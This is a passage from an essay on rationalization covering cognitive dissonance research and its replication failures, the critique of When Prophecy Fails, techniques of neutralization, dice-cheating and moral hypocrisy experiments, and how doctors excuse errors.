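In Festinger's theory, but not in Bem's, a bad feeling drives the change. In 1974 Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper tested this with a harmless pill. They told some students that it would make them tense, others that it would relax them, and the rest that it would have no effect. The students then wrote an essay in favour of banning inflammatory speakers from campus, a ban they opposed.

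Among students who felt free to refuse, those who expected no effect from the pill supported the ban at an average of 9.1 on a 31-point scale. Those who expected to feel tense averaged 3.4, about the same as students who had been told to write the essay. Zanna and Cooper concluded that these students had felt tense because of the essay but blamed the pill, and so had no reason to revise their opinion. Those who expected to feel relaxed averaged 13.4, presumably because feeling tense after taking a pill that was supposed to relax them made them think something was seriously wrong.

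In 1994, Andrew Elliot and Patricia Devine asked students directly about this discomfort. Those who freely chose to write in favour of higher fees reported more discomfort than others if they described their mood right after agreeing to write or right after writing. If they could first report their opinion of the fees, and so change it, their discomfort was back to normal. This is close to what Festinger had predicted, and to the relief Ellen felt after sending her apologies.

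The pill study and Elliot and Devine's first experiment each had only about ten students per group. When researchers mainly publish statistically significant results, small groups can make published effects look larger than they are. With ten people in each group, the observed difference has to be about 0.94 standard deviations to count as significant. If the true effect is 0.2 standard deviations, most such experiments will miss it, and the estimates from the few that detect it will be more than four times too large.

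### The 2024 replication

To find out how well induced compliance works, 39 laboratories in 19 countries ran the same experiment. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) reported the results in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. They based the experiment on a 1983 study by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper about banning alcohol on campus, which had ten people in each group and found an enormous effect of 2.40. Two meta-analyses of induced compliance done before the replication had found average effects of 0.81 and 0.51.

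The researchers registered their plan in advance and recruited 4,898 students. Most of the students gave their opinion of a tuition increase, among other topics, at least a week before they came to the laboratory. There, a computer told them that a university committee wanted arguments in favour of the increase. An experimenter reminded some students that it was completely up to them whether to write, and asked if they agreed to do so. She told others to begin. A third group, who were also free to refuse, suggested other policies for the university to look into. Everyone had up to five minutes to write three short paragraphs, and then gave their opinion of the increase again.

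The main analysis included 3,822 people after exclusions, mostly of students who had guessed the study's purpose or were leaving the university. The table gives the averages.

| | Wrote for the increase, free to refuse | Wrote for the increase, told to write | Wrote on other policies, free to refuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Felt free to decline (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the increase afterwards (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
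| Change in support since the first survey | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Felt uncomfortable while writing (1 to 5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

Students who heard the reminder felt freer to decline, but it had little or no effect on their opinions. The effect of free choice was −0.03, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.10 to 0.04. The result was the same when Vaidis and colleagues left out students who had refused or ignored the instructions, as earlier researchers usually did. Results did not differ significantly between laboratories, so it is unlikely that a few careless ones hid a real effect.

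Students who wrote in favour of the increase became more favourable to it than those who wrote about something else. The effect was small, at 0.26 (interval 0.18 to 0.34), and on average the students remained strongly opposed to paying more. Those who wrote about something else also moved by 0.47 of a point, so only about half of the shift among students who argued for the increase can be due to the essay.

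This part of the result could still support Festinger, whose original theory was about inconsistency rather than freedom. The students who argued against their own opinion also felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than the others, as the theory requires. But the discomfort doesn't seem to have produced the change. Among students who had freely argued for the increase, those who reported more discomfort were less favourable to it afterwards. The students described their feelings only after giving their opinion, though, so those who had changed their minds may already have felt better and remembered the writing as easier. That would fit Elliot and Devine's result. Vaidis and colleagues did not design the study to test the role of feelings, and they are cautious about this finding.

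A simpler explanation, which researchers call self-persuasion, is that people are convinced by the arguments they come up with. A student who spends five minutes listing only arguments for higher fees is like the driver who considered only reasons to think that his brakes were sound. She may find some of her arguments good, and she hasn't been asked for any against them. One way to separate self-persuasion from dissonance would be to give the same task to people with no opinion about fees. The task wouldn't contradict anything they believed, so any shift in their opinions would have to come from the arguments.

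Self-persuasion alone could explain how some rationalizations take hold. Dana thinks of the wet newspapers because she wants the money, but once she has thought of them, they may persuade her somewhat, as any other argument might. The students were arguing for something that would cost them money, so their small shift does not show how far people can talk themselves into a conclusion they welcome.

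### Did the students who had no choice feel free?

Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, who have defended the theory for many years, point out that students who had been told to write still rated their freedom at 4.44, close to the middle of the scale. If these students felt fairly free, they may have experienced dissonance too, and should have changed their opinions as much as the others did. Pauer, Linne and Erb suggested that a blunt instruction may no longer feel like an order, because people who take part in experiments now sign forms telling them they can leave whenever they like, and are used to being offered choices, even about browser cookies.

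Pauer and her colleagues also reanalysed the data and found that, among students who wrote in favour of the increase, those who felt freer changed their opinions more. The replicators replied in *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024). Of the 61 earlier studies they had gathered that reported how free people felt, nine had an even higher figure in the group that was supposed to have no choice, yet were still taken as support for the theory. In the reanalysis, students with strong opinions about fees may have both felt less free while arguing against their own view and changed their opinions less, without one causing the other. The theory also does not explain why, among students who wrote about other policies, those who felt freer became less favourable to the increase.

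The objection has some merit, because nobody knows how little freedom a person must feel before she stops needing to justify what she did. But it holds only if the effect of freedom is all or nothing. If dissonance grows gradually with freedom, the difference between 4.44 and 6.50 should have produced some difference in opinion. With nearly 2,800 students in the two groups, the researchers would almost certainly have detected even a small one. If the effect is all or nothing and the threshold is below 4.44, the nine earlier studies should not have found an effect either.

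In *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), the Harmon-Joneses add that Croyle and Cooper's 1983 study was a poor choice to replicate, because only one of its two experiments found the opinion change. They also say that researchers who expect to find nothing can unintentionally produce that result. The first point is a fair criticism of the study, but it also weakens the evidence for the theory, since textbooks and later researchers have relied on many studies of the same kind. The second is hard to reconcile with the number of laboratories that took part, several of which had found the effect before.

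Their most unusual argument is that OpenAI's GPT-4o also shifts its stated attitudes after writing an essay, and shifts them more when it is given a choice. They suggest that it learned this pattern from people. That may be true, but its training text also included many descriptions of dissonance experiments and their expected results.

Sleegers and colleagues list about a hundred earlier induced-compliance experiments. None was preregistered, and only four averaged more than 40 people per group. One of Steele and Liu's experiments had six people per group. Bem and McConnell's study, in which students who had freely written an essay forgot their earlier opinion, had 16, so its finding about memory needs repeating too. The list does not show that the theory is false, but the hundred or so positive results are much weaker evidence than they seem.

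Sleegers and colleagues also worry that the theory can explain any outcome. If people who should feel dissonance don't change their opinions, a defender can say that they decided the matter was trivial, blamed the tension on something else, or denied that they were responsible. Each explanation may be true, but no result could count against the theory unless researchers say beforehand which one they expect and measure it.

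*Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys* reports evidence from outside the laboratory that men forced into military service do not come to justify it, and that fraternities with harsher initiations are no more united than others. The conscripts are weak evidence, because men who had no choice about serving should feel little dissonance about it. The fraternities are a better test, since students choose to join them, and their result fits poorly with Aronson and Mills's experiment. But fraternities differ in many other ways, and loyalty to a group is not quite the same as thinking well of it.

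### *When Prophecy Fails*

Many people know dissonance theory from a story about a flying-saucer group. Dorothy Martin, a housewife in a Chicago suburb, believed that she received messages from extraterrestrials by automatic writing, in which a spirit or other power is supposed to guide the hand. In 1954 she announced that a great flood would strike on 21 December and that a spacecraft would collect her followers beforehand. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University, and his wife Lillian. Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with several paid observers, all pretending to be believers.

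*When Prophecy Fails* (1956) describes how the group waited through the night for a spacecraft that never came. Early in the morning Martin received a new message saying that her group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. According to the book, believers who had avoided publicity then began telephoning newspapers and trying to win converts. The three psychologists had predicted this. Someone who has given up a great deal for a belief, and has friends who share it, can reduce the dissonance by finding an explanation for the failure. That explanation is easier to accept if more people accept it.

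In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) compared the book with the researchers' notes, from Festinger's recently unsealed papers, and with flying-saucer magazines of the time. He concluded that the group tried to win converts before the prophecy failed and soon stopped trying afterwards.

There is strong evidence that the group sought converts before the predicted flood. In spring 1954 Martin wrote down several messages telling her to spread the news. Laughead published the prophecy in a magazine and planned a book of her teachings, and the notes describe him and others working hard to persuade five teenage visitors that they were among the elect. On 19 December, two days before the flood was due, the researchers themselves wrote that the recruiting almost seemed organized.

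The book also treats similar events differently. In early December Martin spent over an hour explaining her ideas to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots, and the book presents this as part of a period with little recruiting. On 18 December she spent an hour and a half with an air force sergeant, and the book uses this to show how much effort the group was now making.

The researchers also influenced what happened. Martin had decided that Riecken was a person of great spiritual importance, and called him Brother Henry. On the night the prophecy failed, Riecken pressed the others to admit it and scoffed at Martin's first attempt to explain it. He then went outside and asked Laughead to help him with his doubts. Laughead talked about everything he had given up and said, "I can't afford to doubt. I have to believe." Riecken returned to the house and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin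 brightened, according to Festinger's notes, and began to write the message saying that the flood had been called off.

Laughead's words describe dissonance almost perfectly, and nothing suggests that Riecken prompted him to say them. But Laughead was replying to Riecken, who seemed to be begging for reassurance and whom he took for a fellow believer. His words are therefore weaker evidence of what he would have thought if left alone. Another observer, Liz Williams, had joined the group with an invented dream about being rescued from a flood, which Martin took as independent confirmation.

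There is less evidence about what the believers thought later. Martin told a magazine in 1955 that she had not really expected to be picked up physically. She taught for decades under the name Sister Thedra, and the 24 volumes her followers compiled contain no defense of the prophecy and no mention of the message that explained its failure. Kelly found no record that the Laugheads promoted either one, or that they recanted. In May 1955 they waited for another spacecraft, this time on the word of a different psychic. The group seems to have believed Martin's explanation for at least a few days. This is a small example of what the book describes, but it is far from a movement that grows because its prophecy failed.

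Kelly also points out that Festinger changed the story. In the 1956 book, only eight of the 33 people who attended meetings in Michigan were heavily committed, and several people left as the deadlines passed. In *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance*, a year later, Festinger wrote of 25 to 30 people who believed completely.

The historian Aaron Gulyas partly defended the book in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*. He thinks Kelly concentrates too much on recruiting and might have paid more attention to how Martin and the Laugheads became more deeply committed to flying saucers in general. Kelly answers that the three psychologists didn't count such general beliefs. They never argued that disappointed followers of William Miller, who expected Christ to return in the 1840s, should have given up Christianity, only Miller's prediction. Kelly is right about the book's own standard, but Gulyas's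 point still matters for rationalization, because people commonly avoid facing a mistake by keeping a broad belief and quietly dropping the part that failed.

The Harmon-Joneses reply that the book set out five conditions for belief to grow stronger, and never claimed that this would always happen or would last. They add that the theory does not rest on one group, and mention a study in which some Christians read an article denying that Jesus was the son of God. Those who accepted the article as genuine later expressed stronger belief in his divinity. But the researcher could not randomly assign who accepted the article, so these people may have differed from the others from the start. Other researchers who followed groups with failed prophecies, including a Pentecostal group in 1962 and a Baha'i group in the early 1980s, did not find that recruiting increased.

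A commenter on *debunking when prophecy fails*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that if Kelly is right, three psychologists made a bold prediction, watched it fail, and then tried to persuade as many people as possible that it had come true. This would make them a good example of their own theory, but only if they believed what they wrote. Kelly thinks they knew it was false, in which case they were simply deceiving people.

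### Two posters with the same rating

The remaining classic method, the free-choice experiment, doesn't ask people to say anything false. In 1956 Jack Brehm had women rate some household appliances and then choose one of two as a gift. When they rated the appliances again, they liked the one they had chosen more than before and the one they had rejected less. In Festinger's terms, the good points of the rejected appliance and the faults of the chosen one were dissonant with the choice, so the women played them down. Psychologists measure this with the "spread":

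spread = (change in rating of the chosen item) − (change in rating of the rejected item)

For more than 50 years, researchers found that after participants chose between two options, their preferences seemed to spread apart, with the chosen option liked more and the rejected one less. This result appeared in many kinds of participants, including four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys. Then Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that the spread would appear even if nobody's preferences changed. Izuma and Murayama explain the problem in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (2013).

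Suppose a student rates two posters 6 out of 10 each. Ratings are never exact, and she actually likes the first at 7 and the second at 5. Because the ratings are equal, the experimenter offers her a choice between the two posters. She will probably take the first, because she likes it better. When she rates them again, her errors will be different, and on average she will give the first poster 7 and the second 5. The chosen poster has gone up by 1 and the rejected one has gone down by 1, so the spread is 2, although she has not changed her mind about either.

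People don't always choose the thing they like better. If the student took the second poster one time in five, the average spread would be 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2, or 1.2. The argument assumes only that ratings are right on average, that they contain some error, and that people's choices depend at least partly on what they like. All three assumptions are hard to deny.

Researchers also gave people easy choices, such as between something they had rated 9 and something they had rated 3, and thought this was a safeguard. The theory predicts little dissonance after an easy choice, and they found little spread. But the artefact would also produce little spread. If a student takes a poster she rated 9 over one she rated 3, the experimenter learns almost nothing new about what she likes, so there is no reason to expect the ratings to move apart.

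Izuma and Murayama simulated the experiment 10,000 times on a computer, giving imaginary participants fixed preferences and adding random error to their ratings and choices. The ratings of the chosen and rejected items moved apart after hard choices and hardly at all after easy ones. When both items were attractive, the gap came mostly from lower ratings of the rejected item, and when both were unattractive, it came mostly from higher ratings of the chosen one. Dissonance theory predicts this pattern, and most experiments since Brehm's had found it.

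The artefact also explains a result that seemed to show that people can justify a choice without conscious thought or any memory of making it. In 2001 Matthew Lieberman and his colleagues reported that patients with amnesia showed the usual spread after choosing between pictures, although they couldn't remember which ones they had chosen. The artefact would produce this spread because patients still like the pictures they chose, even if they can't remember choosing them.

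One way round the problem is to have a second group rate the items twice before choosing. Their choices can't have affected their ratings, so any spread in that group is due to the artefact, and only the extra spread in the first group can come from choosing. Another way is to make the choice unrelated to what people like. In 2010 Tali Sharot and her colleagues told people that they were choosing between holiday destinations that flashed up too fast to see, when the screen had really shown nonsense. The participants later gave higher ratings to the places they thought they had chosen.

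In 2021 Enisman and two colleagues pooled 43 studies that had corrected for the artefact, with 2,191 participants. The average effect was about 0.4, conventionally between small and medium. So choosing something does seem to make people like it somewhat more, but the evidence is too weak to trust the exact figure. The studies averaged about 50 participants each, and meta-analyses of induced compliance had reported medium to large effects, 0.81 and 0.51, before the 39 laboratories ran their experiment.

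Even if an effect of 0.4 were well established, its cause would still be unclear. The students who thought they had picked a holiday in Greece may have felt uneasy about the places they gave up. Or they may have reasoned, as Bem would expect, that if they had picked Greece they must want to go there. In that case they were making a sensible guess from false information rather than rationalizing.

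## Excuses for wrongdoing and for mistakes

A boy who steals a car has much more to excuse than someone who chooses a holiday. In the 1950s, the leading theory among American sociologists was that delinquents don't need excuses because they belong to groups that reverse ordinary moral standards.

*Techniques of Neutralization* (Sykes and Matza, 1957) argued that most delinquents believe in the rules they break. Many feel guilty or ashamed when the police catch them. A boy who thought stealing was right would instead feel like a martyr, as conscientious objectors did. Delinquents often admire honest people. They are also selective about their victims, and some won't steal from friends or damage a church of their own faith.

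Sykes and Matza argued that moral rules come with exceptions, and that delinquents stretch these further than the law or their neighbours would. Killing is wrong, for example, but soldiers may kill the enemy in battle, and courts accept pleas such as self-defence and insanity. The stretched exceptions neutralize the disapproval that would otherwise hold a person back, so Sykes and Matza called them techniques of neutralization.

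### Five techniques and eight mechanisms

Colin is the unpaid treasurer of an amateur football club. His boiler breaks in January, and he moves £600 from the club's account to his own, meaning to put it back in the spring. Sykes and Matza wrote mainly about teenagers, but Colin could use all five of their techniques to excuse taking the money.

In denial of responsibility, the offender blames an accident or forces beyond his control, such as unloving parents or a slum neighbourhood. He comes to see himself as pushed from outside, much like a billiard ball. Colin, for example, thinks that the bank refused him a loan and left him no choice.

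In denial of injury, the wrongdoer decides that nobody got hurt. A boy who takes a car says he "borrowed" it, and a vandal calls the damage a prank on someone who can afford the repairs. Colin tells himself that the club won't need the money until it pays for the pitch in April.

In denial of the victim, the wrongdoer accepts that he did harm but thinks the other person deserved it, as when a boy steals from a shopkeeper he considers crooked. Colin has kept the books for nine years without pay and feels that the club owes him far more than £600. Wrongdoers also lose sight of victims who are absent or anonymous, and to Colin the club is mostly a name on a bank statement.

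In condemnation of the condemners, a wrongdoer points to the faults of the people who would blame him. He may say that the police are corrupt or that teachers have favourites. Colin suspects that the chairman claims petrol money for journeys he never makes.

The last technique is the appeal to higher loyalties, in which someone breaks the law for the sake of a smaller group such as a gang or a family. Colin, who has two children in a cold house, still believes stealing is wrong and thinks he faces a painful dilemma.

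Sykes and Matza had no new data and described the existing research as scattered. They accepted that the techniques often fail, which is why many delinquents feel guilty anyway. They also said they were interested in what an excuse does, not whether it is true. This leaves a gap, because some excuses are true. The bank may really have refused Colin a loan, and a bad neighbourhood may really have shaped a boy's behaviour.

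The psychologist Albert Bandura later drew up a similar list while studying how decent people come to take part in serious harm. He thought people usually behave well because they expect to reproach themselves if they don't. But this self-reproach isn't automatic, and people can avoid it without giving up their moral standards. Bandura called this moral disengagement. He described eight mechanisms, which change how people see the act, their own part in it, its effects or the victim.

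| Mechanism | What it works on | Nearest technique of neutralization | Colin's version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moral justification | the act | appeal to higher loyalties | A father has to keep his children warm |
| Euphemistic labelling | the act | denial of injury | It's a loan |
| Advantageous comparison | the act | condemnation of the condemners | The chairman's petrol costs the club more |
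| Displacement of responsibility | one's own part | denial of responsibility | They told me to use my judgement with the account |
| Diffusion of responsibility | one's own part | denial of responsibility | The whole committee approves the accounts |
| Distorting the consequences | the effects | denial of injury | The money was just sitting there |
| Blaming the victim | the victim | denial of the victim | They should have paid me years ago |
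| Dehumanization | the victim | denial of the victim | The committee are parasites |

The matches in the third column are rough. Euphemism and comparison don't require anyone to deny a fact. Ethics Unwrapped's *Moral Disengagement*, a teaching page from the University of Texas, gives the example of a manufacturer that says its product kills fewer people than cigarettes do, which may be accurate. Bandura also paid more attention to organizations, where a manager can give an order without carrying it out and an employee can carry it out without having made the decision.

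### The excuse that comes first

If Colin thinks of his reasons in January, before taking the money, they may be why he takes it, whereas reasons he thinks of in February, while looking at the club's bank statement, can only make him feel better. Reasoning before the act is called antecedent rationalization, and Sykes and Matza thought it was the more important kind. Colin wants the £600, but he expects to feel like a thief if he takes it, and that is enough to stop him. Once he has decided that it is a loan, he expects to feel less guilty, and his wish for a warm house outweighs the guilt.

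An excuse made before the theft is one of its causes, unlike one invented afterwards. Colin would still be wrong about his motive if he said he took the money because the club owed him. He took it because he needed a boiler, and the thought of his nine years' work made him more willing to take it.

Colin may never notice himself making an excuse. *Ex ante coherence shifts* (2020), another reply to Cushman's theory, holds that people distort how they see the features of their options while they are still deciding, until one option seems clearly better, and that this distortion drives the choice instead of following it. The April bill might begin to seem smaller to Colin and the January cold more dangerous, so that by the time he opens the banking app, he believes he is doing the sensible thing.

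The criminologist Donald Cressey interviewed 133 prisoners for *Other People's Money*, his classic 1953 book on embezzlement. Many said that when they took the money, they had thought of it as borrowing. But they gave these accounts in prison, after plenty of time to make them sound better.

A better method is to ask the same people about excuses and behaviour several times. Robert Agnew did this in 1994 using yearly interviews with American teenagers. Most disapproved of violence, but many accepted excuses for it, such as that the other person started the fight. Those who accepted more excuses were more violent later. The link was strongest among those who disapproved of violence, as one would expect if excuses let people break their own rules.

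Newer studies suggest that excuses can come before bad behaviour or after it. *Moral disengagement and defender self-efficacy* followed 1,346 Swedish pupils for a year. Pupils who scored higher on moral disengagement in seventh grade were somewhat more likely to take the bully's side in eighth. In *Disengaging from evil*, a study of 502 Dutch adolescents over three years, antisocial behaviour was associated with a relative increase in moral disengagement, so the excuses may have grown out of the behaviour.

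Such results are hard to interpret because some children are consistently both more aggressive and more willing to make excuses than others. Excuses at 13 will therefore predict fights at 14 even if neither causes the other. To avoid this problem, one team surveyed 433 Chinese pupils three times and compared each pupil with his or her own average. When pupils were more aggressive than usual, they later became more willing to excuse harm, but being unusually willing to excuse harm did not predict aggression. In a survey of 3,017 pupils aged 11 to 16, a rise in the wish to be popular predicted both more excuses and more bullying. Some of the link between excuses and bad behaviour therefore probably comes from a shared cause.

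The criminologist Travis Hirschi suggested in 1969 how excuses could come both before and after offences. A boy may think of an excuse only after his first offence, but he already has it before the second. Colin puts the £600 back in April and nobody notices. When his car fails its inspection in October, he doesn't need to persuade himself, because he already believes that he only borrows. Brody and Costa make a similar point in their reply to Cushman, that after a first offence it is hard to tell excuses made beforehand from those made afterwards.

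Excuses may last even longer when other people have heard them. Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, who also replied to Cushman, argue that a person who justifies an act is promising to follow the same values in future, and will look unreliable if he doesn't. A boy who tells his friends that he hit someone for insulting his mother has given himself a reason to hit the next person who insults her.

### Lying about a die

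Surveys measure whether people accept excuses in general. To see whether a particular excuse makes people behave worse, an experimenter has to provide one.

*Justified ethicality* (2011), by Shaul Shalvi and his colleagues, describes an experiment in which participants shook a die under a cup, looked at it through a small hole and reported the number. They earned more for higher numbers, and nobody else could see the die. Some participants rolled once. Others rolled three times, supposedly to check that the die was fair, though only the first roll counted. Someone who rolls a 2, a 5 and a 1 and reports the 5 has lied, but she has the excuse that she did roll a 5.

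The experimenters couldn't tell who had lied, so they compared all the reports with what chance would produce. The table shows the percentages expected if everybody reports the first roll honestly, and if everybody reports the highest of three rolls.

| Number reported | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First roll | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 3.50 |
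| Highest of three rolls | 0.5 | 3.2 | 8.8 | 17.1 | 28.2 | 42.1 | 4.96 |

The reports of people who had rolled three times resembled the second row, and people who had rolled only once lied less. Shalvi and his colleagues concluded that an unused high roll works as an excuse that lets people lie for money and still feel honest. In another test, people thought such a lie was less unethical if the liar had seen the higher number on an extra roll.

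The pattern doesn't look like a minority lying outright while everyone else told the truth. If about 30 per cent of participants had claimed a 6 whatever they rolled and the rest had reported honestly, 6 would still make up about 42 per cent of the reports, but 1 would make up nearly 12 per cent instead of almost none. Forgetfulness doesn't explain it either, since participants who mixed up the rolls and reported one of the three at random would still average 3.5.

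Bassarak, Leib and colleagues (2017), in *What Provides Justification for Cheating*, tested whether people have to roll an extra number themselves to use it as an excuse for lying. They paid 181 students in Göttingen between €1 and €6, depending on the number each student reported for the first roll. One group rolled all three times. The other two groups rolled once and then saw two extra results rolled by another participant, who used the student's die in one group and a different die in the other. All three groups lied to about the same extent, so a number rolled by someone else seems to work as well as an excuse as one people roll themselves.

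This experiment had no group that rolled only once, so it didn't retest the original claim. It also isn't strong evidence that the groups were equal because, by the researchers' calculation, a study of this size had only a 66 per cent chance of detecting a fairly small difference.

Effron et al. (2024), in *Motivated counterfactual thinking and moral inconsistency*, suggest three reasons why things that only could have happened make good excuses: imagining them is easier than collecting facts, nobody can rerun history to check them, and there may be more of them than facts to choose from. If the chairman finds the missing £600 in March, Colin can say that he would have repaid it by then if his overtime had come through.

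Doing good for someone else can also serve as an excuse, much like the appeal to higher loyalties. Mokos, Fedor and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment*, found that people were more dishonest about their dice rolls when charity cost them nothing.

A related result about lying has not replicated. In 2012 Shalvi and two other colleagues reported that people lied more about a die roll when they had to answer quickly, which suggested that lying comes naturally and honesty takes thought. Each of their two experiments had 72 participants. Van der Cruyssen et al. repeated one of them with 428 people in *Does Honesty Require Time?* (2020) and found that time pressure made almost no difference. A second attempt also failed. These replications tested speed, not excuses, but they are a reason to be careful with the 2011 result, which comes from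 a similarly small study.

*Self-serving justifications*, the standard review of this research, distinguishes excuses made before an intentional violation, to make it look acceptable, from those made afterwards, to reduce the discomfort. Shalvi wrote it in 2015 with Francesca Gino, Rachel Barkan and Shahar Ayal. Journals have since retracted four other papers that Gino co-wrote, because of problems with the data. Gino denies committing fraud. The review is useful for sorting excuses into kinds, but readers should check the studies it cites one by one.

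### A coin that favours its owner

The American psychologist Daniel Batson studied people who wanted to seem fair without giving anything up. *In a Very Different Voice* (Batson et al., 1997) reports studies in which each of 80 female students assigned one task to herself and another to a participant she would not meet. One task offered a chance to win a prize, and the other was dull. In the first study, 16 of 20 students took the better task, though only one said afterwards that this had been the moral thing to do.

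In the second study the experimenters mentioned that tossing a coin might be a fair way to decide, and provided a coin. Ten of the 20 students tossed it in private, and nine of these ten then gave themselves the better task. If all ten had obeyed a fair coin, the chance of nine or more getting the better task would have been only about 1 per cent. Several students must have lost the toss and taken the better task anyway.

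Perhaps the students had not decided beforehand what heads meant, and so honestly thought that they had won. Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999), in *Moral Hypocrisy*, tested this with a coin whose two sides were labeled to show who would get which task. The results were still unfair, so the unfairness did not depend on confusion about what heads meant. The results became fair only when the students decided in front of a mirror. Batson and his colleagues took this to mean that people normally avoid comparing what they do with what they believe in, and that seeing their own face makes the comparison harder to avoid.

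If nobody had raised the question of fairness beforehand, the mirror instead led students to adjust their moral standards to match what they had done, and to act less morally. Dana similarly began to think that keeping extra change was all right once she had some.

These experiments were small, and some of the students may have known that they were cheating. Altay and Mercier argue that people excuse themselves mainly to protect their reputations. On that view, a student may have tossed the coin so that she could tell the experimenter she had.

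A well-known extension of this work has replicated poorly. In 2007 Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno reported that people were more forgiving of an unfair act by a member of their own group, even when the groups were artificial. Robertson et al. (2024), in *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"*, tested this with 610 Americans in artificial groups and 606 Democrats and Republicans. They found some bias between groups but did not reproduce the original findings. FORRT's *Moral Hypocrisy*, an entry in a register of replications, lists the attempt as a failure. The coin experiments addressed a different question, which was how people treat their own conduct.

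### Mistakes that nobody intended

Someone who makes an honest mistake has not given in to temptation, so she should find it easier to admit, and often she does. In their reply to Cushman, the philosophers Samantha Berthelette and Christopher Kalbach describe a parent who goes to check on a sleeping baby and turns on the light out of habit. The parent is unlikely to invent a reason for wanting the light on, and would more naturally say, "I forgot the baby was sleeping."

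A doctor who has harmed a patient has much more to lose, and doctors explain their mistakes differently. In a 1984 study, the sociologist Terry Mizrahi followed doctors training in internal medicine. Some denied that there had been a mistake, arguing that medicine is an art with many grey areas, or forgot it. Others admitted that something had gone wrong but blamed the hospital, a senior or junior colleague, the disease or the patient. When an error was too serious to deny or to blame on someone or something else, they tried to distance themselves from it. They still felt guilty and doubted their work.

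Other doctors avoid the word "error". In 2003, Thomas Gallagher and his colleagues held discussions with 46 American physicians and 52 patients. The physicians agreed that they should tell patients about harmful errors, but in practice they often described what had happened without saying that it was an error or why it had occurred. In a 2007 survey by Lauris Kaldjian and colleagues, 97 per cent of physicians said that they would disclose an error that caused minor harm, yet 19 per cent admitted that they had kept one from a patient.

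A doctor who stays silent about her mistake because she fears a lawsuit, and knows that this is her reason, isn't rationalizing. She starts to rationalize when she decides that the news would only upset the patient, if she wouldn't have found that reason convincing for a colleague's error. The thought can be sincere and even correct, which makes it easy for her not to question it further.

Like Ellen's excuse about the trains, these excuses make it harder to learn. Suppose a doctor misses a blood clot in a patient's lung and tells herself that anyone would have missed it, since the patient never mentioned his sore leg. She then has no reason to start asking breathless patients about their legs. If she doesn't tell her colleagues, they don't learn to ask either.

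A series of plausible excuses can also hide a pattern. A nurse who gives five wrong doses in a year might blame a noisy ward, bad handwriting, a new colleague, a difficult patient and a cold, so nobody notices that all five errors happened in the last hour of a night shift.

Albert Wu and his colleagues looked for this effect in 1991, when they asked hospital trainees to describe their most significant mistake of the past year. Of the 114 who replied, 31 per cent described a mistake after which a patient died, and only 24 per cent had told the patient or family. Trainees who accepted responsibility were more likely to report changing their practice for the better, while those who blamed overwork were less likely to.

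More than half of the trainees Wu approached did not reply, and those who did were judging their own improvement. Overwork is also often the true cause of a hospital error. A trainee who made a mistake in the thirtieth hour of a shift may have had little she could do differently, since she didn't control the shift. But blaming the shift would still keep her from noticing anything she could have done, such as asking someone to check the dose.

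### Guilt and shame

Wu and his colleagues also found that trainees who thought their hospital was judgmental were more likely to become defensive, for example by avoiding similar patients. The difference between guilt and shame helps to explain this. Many psychologists follow Helen Block Lewis, who in 1971 described guilt as being about something one has done and shame as being about the kind of person one is. Guilt usually makes people want to confess or repair the damage, and shame makes them want to hide.

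If Colin feels guilty about the £600, he can repay it and tell the committee, and he will probably feel better. But if he feels that he is a thief, repaying the money won't change that, and telling the committee will let everyone else know, so he has more to gain from deciding that it was the club's fault.

To study how guilt and shame relate to reoffending, June Tangney, Jeffrey Stuewig and Andres Martinez interviewed 476 inmates of an American jail and followed up with 332 of them a year after release. Inmates who were prone to guilt were less likely to have reoffended. Proneness to shame did not predict reoffending overall, because it was linked to reoffending in two opposite ways. Inmates prone to shame tended to blame other people, and those who did were more likely to reoffend. But shame that did not lead to blaming others went with less reoffending. The study was observational, so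 inmates who were prone to guilt may have differed in other ways that kept them from reoffending.

Shame doesn't always produce excuses. In 2015, Colin Wayne Leach and Atilla Cidam pooled studies of shame and found that it was linked to constructive behaviour when people could still repair the failure or their reputation. A trainee who gives a wrong dose and notices within the hour can correct it and tell the patient. If the patient has died, she can't put it right, and shame is more likely to lead her to make excuses, even though her colleagues could learn more from that mistake.

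## Whether rationalization does any good

Excuses can keep a doctor from learning and make a second theft easier than the first, yet nearly everyone makes them. Cushman suggests that the habit has lasted because it is useful. In his theory, people who invent reasons for what they have just done often end up with true beliefs they didn't have before. Other researchers published 26 short replies alongside his article, and many accept that rationalization is useful but disagree about what it is useful for.

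### What an instinct can teach

In Cushman's sense, a person rationalizes when she has already acted and then makes up the beliefs and desires that would have made the act sensible, and adopts them. Planning goes in the opposite direction, from beliefs and desires to a choice of action.

Rationalization looks like a bad way to form beliefs. People think a horse is more likely to win as soon as they have bet on it, though the bet doesn't change the horse's chances. Cushman also imagines someone who wants cookies, believes they are in the kitchen and walks into the living room by mistake. If she rationalized, she would decide that she hadn't wanted cookies, or that they were in the living room, and so add a false belief to her mistake. He accepts that rationalizing would do harm if people only ever acted for good reasons or by mistake.

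Much of what people do comes from instinct, habit or social norms, which guide behaviour fairly well without any reasoning about beliefs and desires. Natural selection shaped the instincts, reward and punishment shape the habits, and norms tend to survive if the people who follow them do well. Each therefore carries some information about what is safe or worthwhile, even if the person acting on it couldn't put it into words.

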